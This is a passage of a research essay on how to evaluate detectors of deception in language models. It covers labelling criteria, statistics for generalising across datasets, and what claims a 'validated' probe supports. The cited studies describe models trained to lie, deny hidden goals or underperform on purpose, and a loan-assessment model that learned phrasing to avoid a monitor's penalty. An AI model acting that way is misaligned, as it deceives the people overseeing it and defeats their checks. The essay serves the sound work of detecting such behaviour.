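The fixed-content design fails if the rewriting changes the right answer, and even a small change in wording can do that. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this identity and concluded that the instruction had probably changed what the model believed. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have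 the same effect. A researcher who treated these instructions as two framings of one task would give both answers the same label, and one of the labels would probably be wrong.

### How datasets define deception

Psychiatrists also disagree about diagnoses, but they start from written criteria. The standard American manual requires at least five of nine listed symptoms during the same two weeks for a diagnosis of major depression. Two hospitals can check whether they apply the list the same way by assessing the same patients.

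Deception datasets often label a reply a lie based on how researchers elicited it. In an early version of one dataset that Smith and colleagues examined, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses and says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon. If the model gives a wrong answer to a question it would normally get right, the dataset labels the reply deceptive. But Gemma-3-27B often chose a wrong letter and then said it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to mislead the user would be unlikely to do.

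Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the clearly labelled examples needed to test a detector for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player's bluff is strategic because the player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes, whereas a stick insect fools predators by reflex, without planning to.

Models can be hard to place between these extremes. One was trained to assess loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which avoided the monitor's penalty. The model may have planned this, or training may simply have reinforced a habit of phrasing. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour depends on what it believes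 about the monitor.

Role-play also makes it unclear whether a false reply is dishonest. In a prompt from MASK, the honesty benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance and a description of its own rigid posture, as if it were writing a scene in a novel. The reply counts as dishonest under MASK's rule. When Smith and colleagues asked several models about such prompts, most found them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The question may have raised the doubt, so this doesn't show what a model believes while playing the part. The insider-trading scenario, which several transfer tests use, has the same ambiguity because the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

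Training a model to lie doesn't ensure that it holds the belief it is supposed to be denying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that they held such beliefs. One model, trained to believe that its user was female, still assumed a male user 23 percent of the time. Confirming a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so a carefully checked test set contains only lies that some method can already detect, and these may be easier to detect than lies in deployment.

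Label errors also limit what a developer can certify. If 5 percent of the replies labelled deceptive are really honest, a perfect detector will appear to miss 5 percent of lies, and the developer can't show that the detector's true miss rate is lower. Inconsistent labels may also limit transfer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors on some types of lie and tested them on others. Access to more of the model's layers did not always help. This could be because the label meant something different in each dataset, or because the detectors relied on shortcuts.

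### Narrower properties with clearer labels

One reply is to choose a property that is easier to label. A reviewer can judge whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack by comparing its text with a written policy, without knowing what the model believes. For lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues drop the question of intent and look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing a statement if any of these conditions holds:

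- the conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool
- the model very probably makes the statement once researchers remove the pressure to deny it
- the model could not have done well in its training without learning the statement

The training data relies mainly on the first condition, so a reader can check most labels from the conversation alone. An estimated 0.74 percent of the labels on the 163,016 collected conversations are wrong. That estimate comes from comparing the labels with another language model's judgements, so it would miss errors common to both.

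*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* also defines lying narrowly. The researchers ask the ordinary assistant each question five times and keep the questions it answers consistently and correctly, treating those answers as its default beliefs. By definition, any reply that contradicts a default belief is a lie, even in role-play. Another team can apply the same rule.

The probes trained on knowing falsehoods transferred well. The best had an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting when a software agent was secretly pursuing a side task. On false statements by Chinese models about politically sensitive subjects, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, and the AUROC was above 0.90 on five. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done much worse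 on such models. Clearer labels may explain part of the improvement, but the newer probes also had far more varied training data, and most could use more of the activations.

Smith and colleagues had considered this approach but doubted it would avoid the problem, because whether a falsehood is knowing also depends on what the model believes. The second condition, for example, assumes that removing the pressure doesn't change the belief.

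One of the eight models was trained to do badly at maths and deny it, and the probe's AUROC on its denials was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal. AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, which supports their explanation. But if researchers question the labels only when a probe fails, hardly any result can count against the probe. They need to set the labelling criteria and check the model's beliefs before they see the scores.

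Written criteria also leave room for disagreement. Hopkins and colleagues told their judge models to go by a reply's content and not infer intent. The best judge agreed with a human annotator on about 80 percent of 65 examples. When the team tested whether models judge a message differently if it is presented as their own, 46 percent of the original lie labels changed on review.

Datasets could at least report how reliable their labels are. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) does this for research on human lies, with ratings such as "Clear but not verifiable".

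A probe for a narrower property also covers fewer cases. For example, a detector of knowing falsehoods is not meant to catch a statement that is true but misleading. Natarajan and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most, then build and test a probe for each.

### Counting datasets instead of prompts

Suppose the labels are sound and a probe passes its test on every dataset a developer has. The developer first has to define a pass, for example missing at most 5 percent of attacks at a fixed threshold. If a fraction p of all possible datasets would fail, the chance that k randomly drawn datasets all pass is (1 − p)^k. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

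p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

A probe that passes on all eight datasets tested could still fail on up to 31 percent of datasets. If it passes on 29, the bound drops to 9.8 percent. Getting the bound below 5 percent takes 59 datasets with no failures, or 93 with one. Adding prompts to the same eight datasets makes each result more certain but does not lower the 31 percent bound.

A pass-or-fail count ignores how well the probe did on each dataset. Suppose its AUROCs on eight datasets are 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.70 and 0.64. Their mean is 0.85 and their standard deviation is 0.12. The 95 percent confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.75 to 0.95, but a developer about to use the probe on a ninth dataset needs a prediction interval for a single new score:

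mean ± t × SD × √(1 + 1/k)

For eight datasets, t is 2.36, so the interval runs from about 0.55 to the maximum of 1. Even with unlimited datasets, the lower end would rise only to about 0.61 if the mean and spread stayed the same. Narrowing the interval much further would require a probe that performs more consistently across datasets.

The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which can't be quite right near the maximum of 1. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia*, a plan for testing medical models across many studies, therefore converts each AUROC to log(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)) first. With that conversion, the same eight scores give an interval from 0.38 to 0.99, so the ninth score could even fall below 0.5, which would mean a reversed ranking. The plan also separates real differences between studies from chance variation within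 them, which matters when some datasets are small.

Actual deception probes can be less predictable than this example. Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.165. For an eleventh dataset, the first formula gives a range from 0.30 to the maximum of 1.0, which excludes very little.

### The next dataset

All these calculations assume that the datasets are exchangeable, meaning that we have no advance reason to expect the next dataset to be harder or easier than the others. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* states this condition for heart-disease models, saying that the interval applies to future validation studies that are "comparable to the studies included". Researchers can list the hospitals in a country and draw some at random, but nobody has a list of all the sources of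 prompts that a chatbot will receive, and the public datasets are only those that somebody chose to build.

Many of those datasets also resemble one another. If ten groups wrote 59 datasets, and a probe always passed or failed on all of a group's datasets together, the developer would effectively have ten results, and the bound would be 26 percent instead of just under 5 percent. Splitting one dataset into six would raise k without adding evidence. Writing more framings has the same limitation, because even the 36 in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* were not a random sample.

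Development and deployment weaken the assumption further. If a team keeps changing a probe until it passes on every dataset, those passes no longer predict whether it will pass on the next one. Attackers search for prompts that the probe misses, so they may avoid prompts like those it caught in earlier datasets, which would make the next dataset harder. The figure of 31 percent for eight datasets is therefore optimistic for a probe that faces attackers, and the formula can't show by how much.

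### Evidence for three claims

The word "validated" can refer to any of these tests. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that the term is ill defined and that people may mistake it for a sign of approval for clinical use. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) go further and title their paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by stating which prompts and models a claim covers.

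The easiest claim to support is that the probe works on other prompts from the same source, on the same model. This requires a random sample of those prompts, labelled by written criteria, with related prompts counted together. The developer must fix the probe and its threshold before the test. If the probe then catches all of 59 independent attacks, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 percent. If it flags none of 299 independent harmless prompts, the developer can claim a false alarm rate below 1 percent with the same confidence.

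The test must also cover the whole procedure, including how the developer sets the threshold. Cooney and colleagues found that Apollo Research's released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the probe judged whole replies. With a threshold based on whole replies, the probe caught 73.2 percent of the deception, down from at least 96 percent.

A claim about new prompts on the same model needs results from whole datasets left out of training, grouped by author and template, with the threshold still fixed. The developer should report every result and a prediction interval along with the average. Tests that vary the framing while keeping the content fixed can show whether presentation drives the score, and a text-only classifier shows how much of the task can be solved from the wording alone. A claim about future sources would need about 59 independent sources without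 a failure and a reason to think that the next one will resemble them. A developer with eight datasets can make a narrower claim about those eight kinds of prompt, which does not depend on exchangeability. If attackers can adapt, the developer also needs tests in which people try to evade the probe.

For a new model, the developer has to show that the probe still works, and the safest way is to repeat the tests on every new version. If the probe detects harmful requests, the developer can reuse the old prompts and labels and only has to recompute the activations. If it detects lies, the new model has to produce new replies, and researchers have to check the model's beliefs again. To claim in advance that a probe will work on future models, a developer would need results from many models, all for the same unchanged probe or the same translation method. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models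 but trained new probes for each one, so their results don't show that one probe can serve several models.

Even a newly trained probe may fail if the new model lies for a different reason. One of Cooney and colleagues' probes reads the model's activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?". The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85 on two hidden behaviours produced by a prompt, but its median balanced accuracy across the models trained to lie was 0.65.

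Cooney and colleagues also describe what researchers would need to do to claim a less than 5 percent chance that a model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control. Researchers would need to measure the miss rate on lies that contradict verified beliefs. They would also need to show that the model had not made its lies easier to detect during the test, and that the pressure to evade detection was as strong for the test lies as it is in the training of a leading model. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from meeting this standard.
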